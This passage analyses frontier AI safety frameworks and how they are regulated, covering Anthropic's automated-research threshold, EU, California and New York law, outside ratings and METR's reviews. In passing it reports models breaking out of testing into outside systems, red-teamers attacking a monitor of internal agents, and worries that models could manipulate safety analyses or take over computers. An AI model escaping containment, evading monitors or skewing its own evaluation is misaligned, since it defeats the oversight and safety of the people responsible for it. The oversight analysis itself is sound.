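On November 19, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish account of a *Financial Times* report, described Anthropic as having "activated" part of its policy. It also reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had condemned the company for racing toward AI that can build itself. "Activated" suggests that prepared measures came into force, but Anthropic wrote in its filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

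The policy lists five things the company plans to do at this threshold. METR had reviewed the automated-research section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had covered another section for METR, fairly lightly.

| Planned response | Position after the declaration |
|---|---|
| Complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | Under way: Anthropic had begun two projects |
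| Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, an "eyes on everything" state | Still a plan: the filing warned that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" |
| Assess the models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings | Partly ready: Anthropic had tested its alignment arguments less than it intended |
| Find jailbreaks better than participants in its public reward program do | Ready since October 6 for the biological weapons classifiers |
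| Publish risk reports on all of this, with at least one outside review | Partly ready: METR had reviewed two sections of the August report, and the next report is due by mid-February 2027 |

Anthropic finished only the jailbreak work. In February it had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would complete it by January, so finishing three months early was a success. But the policy calls for better testing of the company's deployment safeguards in general, and the comparison covered only one family of classifiers.

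None of the five measures would slow Anthropic's research. Its more demanding standards for this threshold are recommendations for the whole industry. Under these standards, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a state-backed team could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own employees, including the chief executive, could not get around its rules. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. That argument would need unusually strong evidence, because by this stage the models may be doing much of the analysis and could manipulate it. Anthropic's security does not meet the standard for preventing theft.

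Anthropic's declaration also may not trigger the duties that should follow from it. Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold as a company, but several of its commitments apply to a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold. It had just said that its newest released model did not cross it. If the only models that qualify are ones Anthropic has not yet built, its duty to commission an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report has not begun.

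The same problem affects the special analysis that Anthropic must produce within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks. If the November 10 determination had concerned such a model, the analysis would be due by December 10. A determination about future models may not trigger the 30-day deadline.

Anthropic's duty to delay when it is alone in the lead can apply before a model exists, because it covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop". The declaration may have satisfied that part of the condition. The other part requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, which is unlikely in a race as tight as the one Amodei describes. But Anthropic has not published its conclusion on whether the condition is met, and a reader of the policy would reasonably expect one with the declaration.

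### Trigger, owner, branch and sequel

The trigger worked fairly well on timing. Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had a model that clearly met it, and did so while preparing to sell shares, when admitting a danger could have been expensive, though investors may also have liked the news that research was speeding up. The trigger worked poorly on clarity. The company changed the wording twice in five months, and its public estimate in August left out the doubts in the private version. This kind of trigger is also becoming harder to observe. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even in public models.

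Anthropic could make the trigger clearer without revealing its methods. It could name one index and one past period as the baseline, publish its estimate with a range every quarter, and treat the threshold as met once the range includes two. Under that rule, the company would have crossed the threshold by October according to METR's main analysis, which gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

Who made the decision is less clear than the policy suggests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally make this judgment when approving a risk report, but this determination came between reports. The filing uses "we" for the decision-maker, so the public does not know whether those two executives decided or whether the board took part.

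Anthropic had a list of worthwhile projects for its branch, but no order ready to issue. The strongest measures came 20 days later, when Amodei announced the delay in training, the pause in general releases and the 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps with research. These went well beyond the five planned responses, and he presented them as voluntary steps toward the principles he wants legislators to adopt, not as something the threshold required. Anthropic was like a headquarters that saw the launchers move, had only a repair schedule for the northern road, and improvised a decent convoy plan, which worked because the danger allowed three weeks to make it.

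The 14-day wait suits this threshold particularly well because it directly limits how soon one model can help build the next. If Anthropic had written such a wait into its policy beforehand, the declaration could have started it automatically, and outsiders could have debated its length before a product depended on it.

What follows the declaration is the weakest part. Anthropic has several decisions to make in early 2027, including whether to begin training its next model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a policy framework on the speed of AI research, because rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough. Anthropic set that goal on October 19, three weeks before the declaration.

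Anthropic has already met the policy's only threshold for automated research, so the policy would require nothing new if the pace of progress tripled or if models became able to replace the entire research staff. It also has no rule for standing down if the acceleration turned out to be a temporary jump, which METR could not rule out. The most useful addition would be a second threshold, perhaps at a tripled pace, with a named decision owner and a limit on internal use of new models that takes effect as soon as Anthropic declares the threshold met.

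## If-then rules in law and in proposed regulation

Anthropic could add a second automated-research threshold to its policy and remove it months later. Legislation can limit that freedom. Karnofsky hoped voluntary commitments would serve as a trial run for regulation, and by the end of 2025 the European Union, California and New York had all adopted rules built around the frameworks developers were already publishing.

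A law can require a developer to write and follow a framework without ever requiring it to stop. Even a law that does require a developer to stop can leave officials without a plan if the developer refuses. The questions a staff officer would ask a company therefore apply to a government too: who sets the threshold, who watches for it, who decides, and which orders the authority has drafted.

### The European code of practice

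The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most advanced models. The duties are broad, so in July 2025 a group of independent experts published a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes the code as voluntary. A company that does not sign it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

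The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the if-then rules. Every signatory must have a framework that defines "systemic risk tiers", its term for capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can already do. Every framework must include tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy leaves out cyberattacks, which a signatory may do only if it covers them in a separate document.

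The framework must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions. It corresponds to the time the launchers need to reach a firing position in the port example. Neither Anthropic's weapons entry nor OpenAI's cyber entry included a similar estimate. The code does not require companies to estimate how long they need to prepare the safeguards, which corresponds to the time needed to repair the northern road. Signatories only have to describe in general terms the new safeguards they plan for the next six months of development.

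When a signatory compares a model with its tiers, it must leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, tests that underestimate it, and safeguards that someone has bypassed or switched off. Such a margin would have been useful at Anthropic while its contractors were working without the weapons filters.

The code also contains a duty to stop. Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must reduce them before continuing. It must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, withhold, restrict or recall the model. A developer that has signed the code is bound by a version of this duty even if it has dropped the promise to halt from its own policy, as Anthropic did.

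How much this duty forbids depends on how much risk the company considers acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that signatories choose their own level of risk but have to fix the criteria in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance to suit a particular release. That protection is limited, because signatories may update their frameworks if they record what changed and why. They must confirm a framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. If the two weeks also apply to updates, which the wording leaves unclear, signatories could not make a change as late as Anthropic did when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

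The company does most of the observing as well, sometimes with outside evaluators. Before release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report explains why the company thinks the risks are acceptable, how it made the decision, and what foreseeable conditions would make its explanation no longer hold. A military planner would approve of that last requirement, because the developer must write down in advance what should change its mind. The report must also include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. But the developer does not have to wait for the office's approval, and the code does not set out what officials will do if a company crosses a tier unprepared.

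### The Commission's first case

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web, it can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Its first case concerns two escapes during the summer, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations during testing. The AI Office read the documents that the two companies had disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient. It then asked both companies for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

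As of December 6, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings in December or January.

OpenAI had disclosed its attack in July. While the Commission gathered information, OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, resumed it and released the model. Some of the Commission's delay was unavoidable, since it had no powers until August. Officials can impose a fine just as well after a long investigation, but an order to hold back a dangerous model has to come before the release.

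The Commission may also lack authority over the incidents, because the Act exempts research and both models escaped during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If it loses that argument, the binding part of European law will mostly start to apply when a model is sold, after some of the most serious dangers have already appeared.

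Officials also depend on companies to tell them what has happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes a May 2026 incident, involving the software-sharing service RubyGems, that OpenAI did not report. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The duty to report depends on one legal definition whose scope is uncertain, so a company may honestly conclude that it has nothing to report. In the port example, the headquarters would rely on the depot to announce that the launchers had left.

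### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Both figures determine which companies the law covers, but neither measures what a model can do.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of these developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. The legislature set no capability thresholds itself, but the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its own thresholds and how it applies safeguards.

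The most important words are "comply with", because they make it a violation of the law for a developer to break its own published rule. Developers that did so used to risk mainly embarrassment, but the state's attorney general can now seek a civil penalty for violations (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

If a developer's framework commits it to halt at a certain capability, ignoring that commitment could therefore be illegal in California. OpenAI's promise to halt is in its Preparedness Framework, but it wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. A court might have to decide which document counts before considering whether OpenAI had halted enough.

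The law may also discourage clear promises. A company that faces a penalty for breaking a specific rule has a reason to publish a vague one. Anthropic could hardly violate its statement that it "would strongly consider" a pause, but a prosecutor could have tried to show that it had broken its 2023 promise to pause.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares it with California's law. The act requires large developers to publish and implement frameworks that "describe in detail" their tests for catastrophic capabilities and their safeguards. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. California allows only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

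| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Developer, but it must be measurable | Developer | Developer |
| Who observes it | Developer, with some outside evaluators; the AI Office receives a report | Developer | Developer |
| Who decides to stop | Developer, which may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable; the Commission can restrict market access | Developer, under its own framework | Developer, under its own framework |
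| What the authority has prepared | Powers to evaluate, restrict and fine. *Blank:* response to a crossed tier | Civil penalties. *Blank:* response to a crossed threshold | Incident reporting. *Blank:* response to a crossed threshold |

### Proposals for public triggers

In the May 2024 *Science* article *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed that governments adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Companies' if-then commitments would fill the gap until the rules were ready.

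Later that year, another group of researchers called for "evidence-based" AI policy. They proposed a blueprint that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to possible policy responses, according to Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The conditions could be model capabilities or demonstrated harms. A demonstrated harm is a late trigger, like the first rocket landing on the bridge, but it is much harder to dispute than a test result. Many people who used the phrase "evidence-based" doubted that AI would ever cause a catastrophe. Both they and their opponents could accept the blueprint for the reason Karnofsky gave, that it would impose little burden if the danger never came.

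California's governor asked a group of experts for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the group produced, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It mainly discusses thresholds, such as a number of computing operations or users, for deciding which developers should have to disclose information, undergo outside assessment or report harmful incidents. The experts advised officials to prepare to change what a threshold measures, as well as the number. That is sound advice for capability thresholds too, since models have become too capable for whole families of tests to measure.

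OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for federal rules within eight days of each other in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American research organization, found that the plans differed sharply: OpenAI's would have an outside evaluator examine a model without the power to block its release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

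Anthropic says its plan goes further than California's and New York's laws, partly because developers would have to publish regular risk reports and work with independent evaluators. The Decoder adds that they would report serious security incidents within 15 days. The government would also rate evaluators and help assign them, so that a company could not pick a lenient one. This would partly fix a weakness in all the current laws, which let the developer choose the test and interpret the result.

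In September, Amodei proposed slowing AI down, or "pacing the frontier", because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over computers across the internet. He wanted companies to admit embedded evaluators first. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

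His November essay turned this into five principles for legislation, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or testers they license examine every frontier model. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
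3. Developers admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement, for instance through a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors.
5. Legislation moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle closes the gap that may defeat the Commission's first case, because the government's authority would begin well before a product reaches the market. The fourth contains a usable trigger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei suggested a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Häggström found six waits of 14 days each hopelessly short. At the suggested length, six waits would total 360 to 540 days, enough time to finish some of the security work that Anthropic's roadmap schedules for 2027.

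### A public owner for the decision

Amodei is asking the government to take a decision away from companies like his own, mainly because of competition. Even if nearly every developer behaved safely, one that did not could endanger everyone, and a regulator could give orders to rival developers, which no company can do. He therefore thinks nobody should rely on self-regulation as a complete solution.

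A regulator could also know things that no competitor does. Whether Anthropic has to delay depends on whether it is alone in the lead, and it expects that it often won't be able to tell. The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks from the companies that signed the European code, along with descriptions of how they plan to develop their models over the next six months. Officials with that material from every leading developer could work out who was ahead and act on that without revealing one company's secrets to another.

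Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the race more dangerous, but objects to letting him set the pace. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This is a good reason to check whether the details of Amodei's plan favor Anthropic. It is also an argument for a public decision owner, which the plan would create.

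Skeptics of fixed legal thresholds argue that too little is known to set them. A 2024 essay in Transformer described three camps. One wanted if-then commitments to stay voluntary, another wanted governments to require companies to write and follow their own, and the third wanted governments to write them. The essay favored the second approach, which California later adopted. It argued that companies would ignore their promises under competitive pressure unless someone held them to account, but that nobody knew enough about dangerous capabilities, tests or safeguards to put specific rules into law.

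The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) calls the same problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Slow legislation makes the dilemma worse. Transformer imagined that a law might take 24 months. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 34-fold in that time. If a legislature picked a hard test when it began drafting, every leading model would probably pass it before the law took effect.

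Anthropic's automated-research threshold can support either side of this dispute. If Congress had written the February 2026 wording into law, developers might have been stuck with a definition that nobody could apply. But Anthropic would also have been unable to make the threshold harder to meet in July, shortly before its next risk report. Legislators cannot know in advance whether fixing a definition in law will block a needed correction or stop a developer from avoiding the rule.

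Governments' lack of information is a serious objection today, as the Commission's experience shows, but new laws could require companies to give better access. A shortage of staff may be easier to overcome than critics suggest. METR's study of Anthropic's pace took the equivalent of fewer than three full-time people. A regulator could staff similar studies of a handful of companies if it could hire people with the same skills and get the same access.

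The objection that thresholds become outdated applies mostly to the numbers and tests. A legislature could leave those to an agency and settle the parts that age more slowly: who may block a model, on what kind of finding, for how long and with what right of appeal. The agency could then revise a test within weeks. It might relax a test under political pressure, as a company might under commercial pressure, but it would have no product of its own to launch. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process for blocking decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

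No American agency is likely to get such powers soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. This makes state law more important. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disagrees with much of Amodei's strategy but strongly supports him on this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as testing different approaches. When thresholds become outdated quickly, it helps to have several legislatures that can correct them.

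### What governments would do at the trigger

Europe and the American states have thresholds but no planned official response, while China is closer to having a planned response without thresholds. China's emergency law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues explain that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance that sorts generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and sets out procedures for every phase.

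China also requires companies to register public-facing models that could influence opinion and pass a security assessment before release. These assessments mainly concern content, such as whether a model upholds "core socialist values", rather than whether it could help someone build a weapon. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers maintain frontier safety frameworks. They assign the frameworks to the prevention and monitoring phases, and compare them to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes.

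Chinese developers already have a model for such thresholds. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Officials could link these lines to the emergency system by deciding in advance that a model crossing a red line counts as an incident of a certain severity. Each ministry would then know its role before anyone was hurt. However, the guidance is only advisory, and an official procedure for a cyberattack or a tampered model may not suit a dangerous model still inside a laboratory.

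| Proposal | Trigger | Prepared government response |
|---|---|---|
| *Science* article (2024) | Capability milestones | Yes, in outline: strict rules take effect automatically, and governments prepare to license or halt development |
| Evidence-based blueprint (2024) | Capabilities or demonstrated harms | Partly: a list of candidate responses |
| California expert report (2025) | Measures such as computing power or number of users | Stops at disclosure, assessment and incident reporting |
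| OpenAI's federal plan (2026) | An outside evaluation | Stops at the trigger: the evaluator cannot block a release |
| Anthropic's plan and Amodei's principles (2026) | A failed test, or a much more capable new model | Yes: block a release or training, or impose a wait. *Blank:* what would end a block |
| Zhang and colleagues' plan for China (2026) | Thresholds in developers' frameworks | Partly: an existing emergency system, not designed for capability thresholds |

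Amodei's waiting period is the most complete of these responses, because it starts automatically and ends on a known date. But like Anthropic's voluntary version, it can end before the safety work is done. With a block, by contrast, the government could keep a model off the market indefinitely unless the law also sets out what the developer must show to have the block lifted.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) gives a practical reason to settle such details now. He expects governments to try to slow AI soon, whether or not they have a plan. If officials ask for a clever method and nobody has one, he thinks they will choose a crude one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two, banning new models, or telling chief executives that AI may no longer improve itself. Similarly, an unprepared headquarters closes every road because it has not worked out which one the launchers threaten.

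Leicht recommends preparing three methods and using them in sequence. Input limits restrict the resources, such as computing power, that developers can use to improve AI. They are easy to measure, but he thinks companies could easily game them. Safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before going further, and speed limits cap how much progress it may make in a given time. A government could draft an order for each method, naming the official who would sign it, the legal authority, its maximum duration and the evidence that would end it. It could then rehearse the orders with the companies to learn how long a developer needs to stop a training run safely and whether anyone outside the company could tell that it had stopped.

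## What outside reviewers have found

Regulators have only begun to examine AI developers, so nonprofits still do most of the outside checking of if-then commitments. Some nonprofits grade the rules in a company's framework, while others examine a decision the company has made and the evidence behind it. A company can do well in one kind of review and badly in the other, because it may apply good rules carelessly or make prudent decisions under vague rules.

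### Grades for the written rules

Probably the most detailed grades come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes them and sets thresholds, how it treats them with safeguards, and how it governs its decisions.

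A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for a partial answer, 50% for a moderate one with important gaps, and 75% for a well-developed one. Scores of 90% and 100% require excellent or exemplary detail. The wording "we will" earns more than "we may consider". The graders gave extra weight to the criteria they thought most important, then counted the four areas equally.

Anthropic came first with 34%. It scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analyzing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, an average of 34.25%. Within governance, it got 90% for letting employees report problems safely and 75% for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, but 25% for internal audit and 0% for a management committee on risk.

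The median score was 18%, and the lowest was 8%, for Cohere. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Other dangerous industries took decades to develop their practices, and the graders call their benchmark aspirational. It is fairer to compare each framework with what other AI developers already promise. A framework that copied the best published answer to every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

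The gap is widest in governance, where this composite framework would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies could write much better rules about who decides and who checks by borrowing from one another. In risk analysis, which includes thresholds, even the composite would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do this part well. Stelling and colleagues caution, however, that companies outside the leading five hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and that these companies may find it easier to promise a lot because they face less pressure to carry it out.

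Several criteria correspond closely to cells in a military decision support matrix.

| Criterion | Best score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds, in words | 50%: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Google DeepMind 25% |
| Security standard for each threshold, in words | 90%: G42 | Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, OpenAI 10% |
| Standard for misuse safeguards, in words | 75%: OpenAI | Anthropic 50%, Meta 10% |
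| Standard for misuse safeguards, in numbers | No company above 10% | |
| Reasons why the safeguards are enough for the threshold | 50%: Google DeepMind | OpenAI and Meta 25%, six companies 10% or less |
| Promise to halt if safeguards fall short | 50%: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI | The other eight 25% or less |
| Named owners for risks | 75%: Microsoft | Anthropic and NVIDIA 50%, nine companies 25% or less |
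| Procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | 75%: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI and Cohere 10% |
| Escalation and emergency procedures | 75%: NVIDIA | Anthropic, G42 and xAI 50%, five companies 10% or less |

Most frameworks describe a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead but are much vaguer about the criteria. None of the twelve companies set a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed. Eight scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds.

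The four companies that share the top mark for halting, 50%, made different promises. OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical level but did not discuss withdrawing a model already in use. Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not apply if a competitor had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down. Anthropic was graded on its May 2025 policy and withdrew its promise to halt in February 2026, after the grading had finished.

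Losing those marks would hardly have changed Anthropic's rank. Even with a zero for all of risk analysis, its overall score would have fallen to 29%, second to OpenAI's 33%. For readers who mainly want to know whether a company would stop, the score on that one criterion is more useful than the total.

The graders also checked whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. A company could set a threshold far too high and still score well for having one. xAI's practice differed from its draft framework, which contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber, and in August it published a final framework without them.

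Stelling and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind's framework had become vaguer. Version 2.0 named three councils involved in governance, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantially faster AI research. Version 3.0 replaced the councils with an "appropriate governance function" and the number with "historical rates". The company gave no clear justification for the edits, so the graders could not tell whether anything had changed internally. They conclude that current frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own planning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

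### Where the raters disagree

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on safety frameworks and five other domains, including safety research, present harms and whistleblower protection, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. For the frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but the seven experts decided the grades and could weigh the evidence as they saw fit.

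| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% each | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
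| Magic | 11% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | No framework | D- each | D- each |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | No framework | F each | F each |

Both sets of raters put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta one point ahead because it made more explicit commitments on modeling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind used more wording that left it discretion. One point means little on a scale where many steps are 25 points apart. The panel placed Google DeepMind slightly ahead on frameworks and much further ahead overall, because the overall rating also counted its testing and safety research. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, also used broader evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20%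 and Meta 5%.

The panel was also generous to some companies that had published no framework. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, promised one at the Seoul summit in 2024 and still has none, but it received a D- on frameworks, partly because it has a dedicated safety team. xAI published a framework and received a D, only one step higher.

In other cases the raters judged the same arrangement differently. SaferAI's graders gave OpenAI 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group, but the Future of Life Institute was concerned with what would restrain the leaders the group advises, and recommended removing their power to override it. SaferAI's graders also gave Anthropic 75% for promising outside reviews of its compliance, while a member of the institute's panel complained that the company had "no independent audit" of its safety evaluations.

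The raters' evidence also came from different dates. By June 2026 the panel could consider Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to halt. One member thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended reversing it, but Williams and Freund thought dropping the promise was the best of the three options they considered. The institute campaigns on AI risks, so its recommendation is unsurprising, but the panel also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar commitments.

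### METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report

Reviewers have to examine a company's evidence to tell whether it judged a particular model correctly, which grading its framework cannot show. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR examined this argument claim by claim in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

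Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1%, so even if all 16 had ticked it, the result would have been consistent with nearly even odds.

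Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and four then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic had followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. METR objected that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard.

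The wording of the survey may have had a similar effect. Employees could see from its title that it concerned ASL-4, the next safety level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge such things well, because it had found in earlier randomized trials that developers are poor at estimating AI's effect on their own work.

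Anthropic's reasoning also had problems. It treated AI research as an early indicator for automation in other fields, such as weapons development, without justifying that assumption. It also ruled out full automation without considering how much a model might speed up research that was only partly automated. For example, people might still choose the direction of research while AI ran and analyzed every experiment.

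METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence outside the report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research. This is good evidence, but some of it existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. In the port example, a staff would get the same kind of evidence that the bridge was out of range by leaving the trucks on it for three months.

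METR began its review on March 6, sent Anthropic a draft on April 14 and published on May 8. Before publication, it prepared a second version that accounted for two corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would disclose that one participant had not directly answered the key question, and would describe the assumed software improvements as "modest", as the survey had done. These corrections made the account of the survey more accurate but did not strengthen the survey as evidence.

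Anthropic made more important changes with its August report, when it answered the objection about partial automation and gave METR more data. The February review therefore worked well for improving the next assessment. But it could not have affected the release of Opus 4.6, and it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already built when METR published the review.

### Reviews of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

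By November 2026, METR had published no comparable review of a threshold decision by OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and it appears that no other organization had either. The closest reviews at OpenAI examined parts of the evidence. In October 2025, METR described its recommendations for the safety experiments on gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable models, and how OpenAI had responded. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

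None of this work addressed whether OpenAI was right to treat Astra as possibly Critical, which research it should have paused, or whether it had enough evidence to resume.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. METR assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. The access was unusually deep, but METR used it to compare risks across the industry, not to check one company's decision about a threshold.

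The Future of Life Institute found few other checks. One member of its panel noted that Google DeepMind had "no formal audit", and OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after it had used a model widely inside the company. Anthropic has received more detailed criticism than its competitors largely because it allowed an outside review, so the lack of similar criticism of the others is not evidence that they made better decisions.

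### Redactions, vetoes and ties

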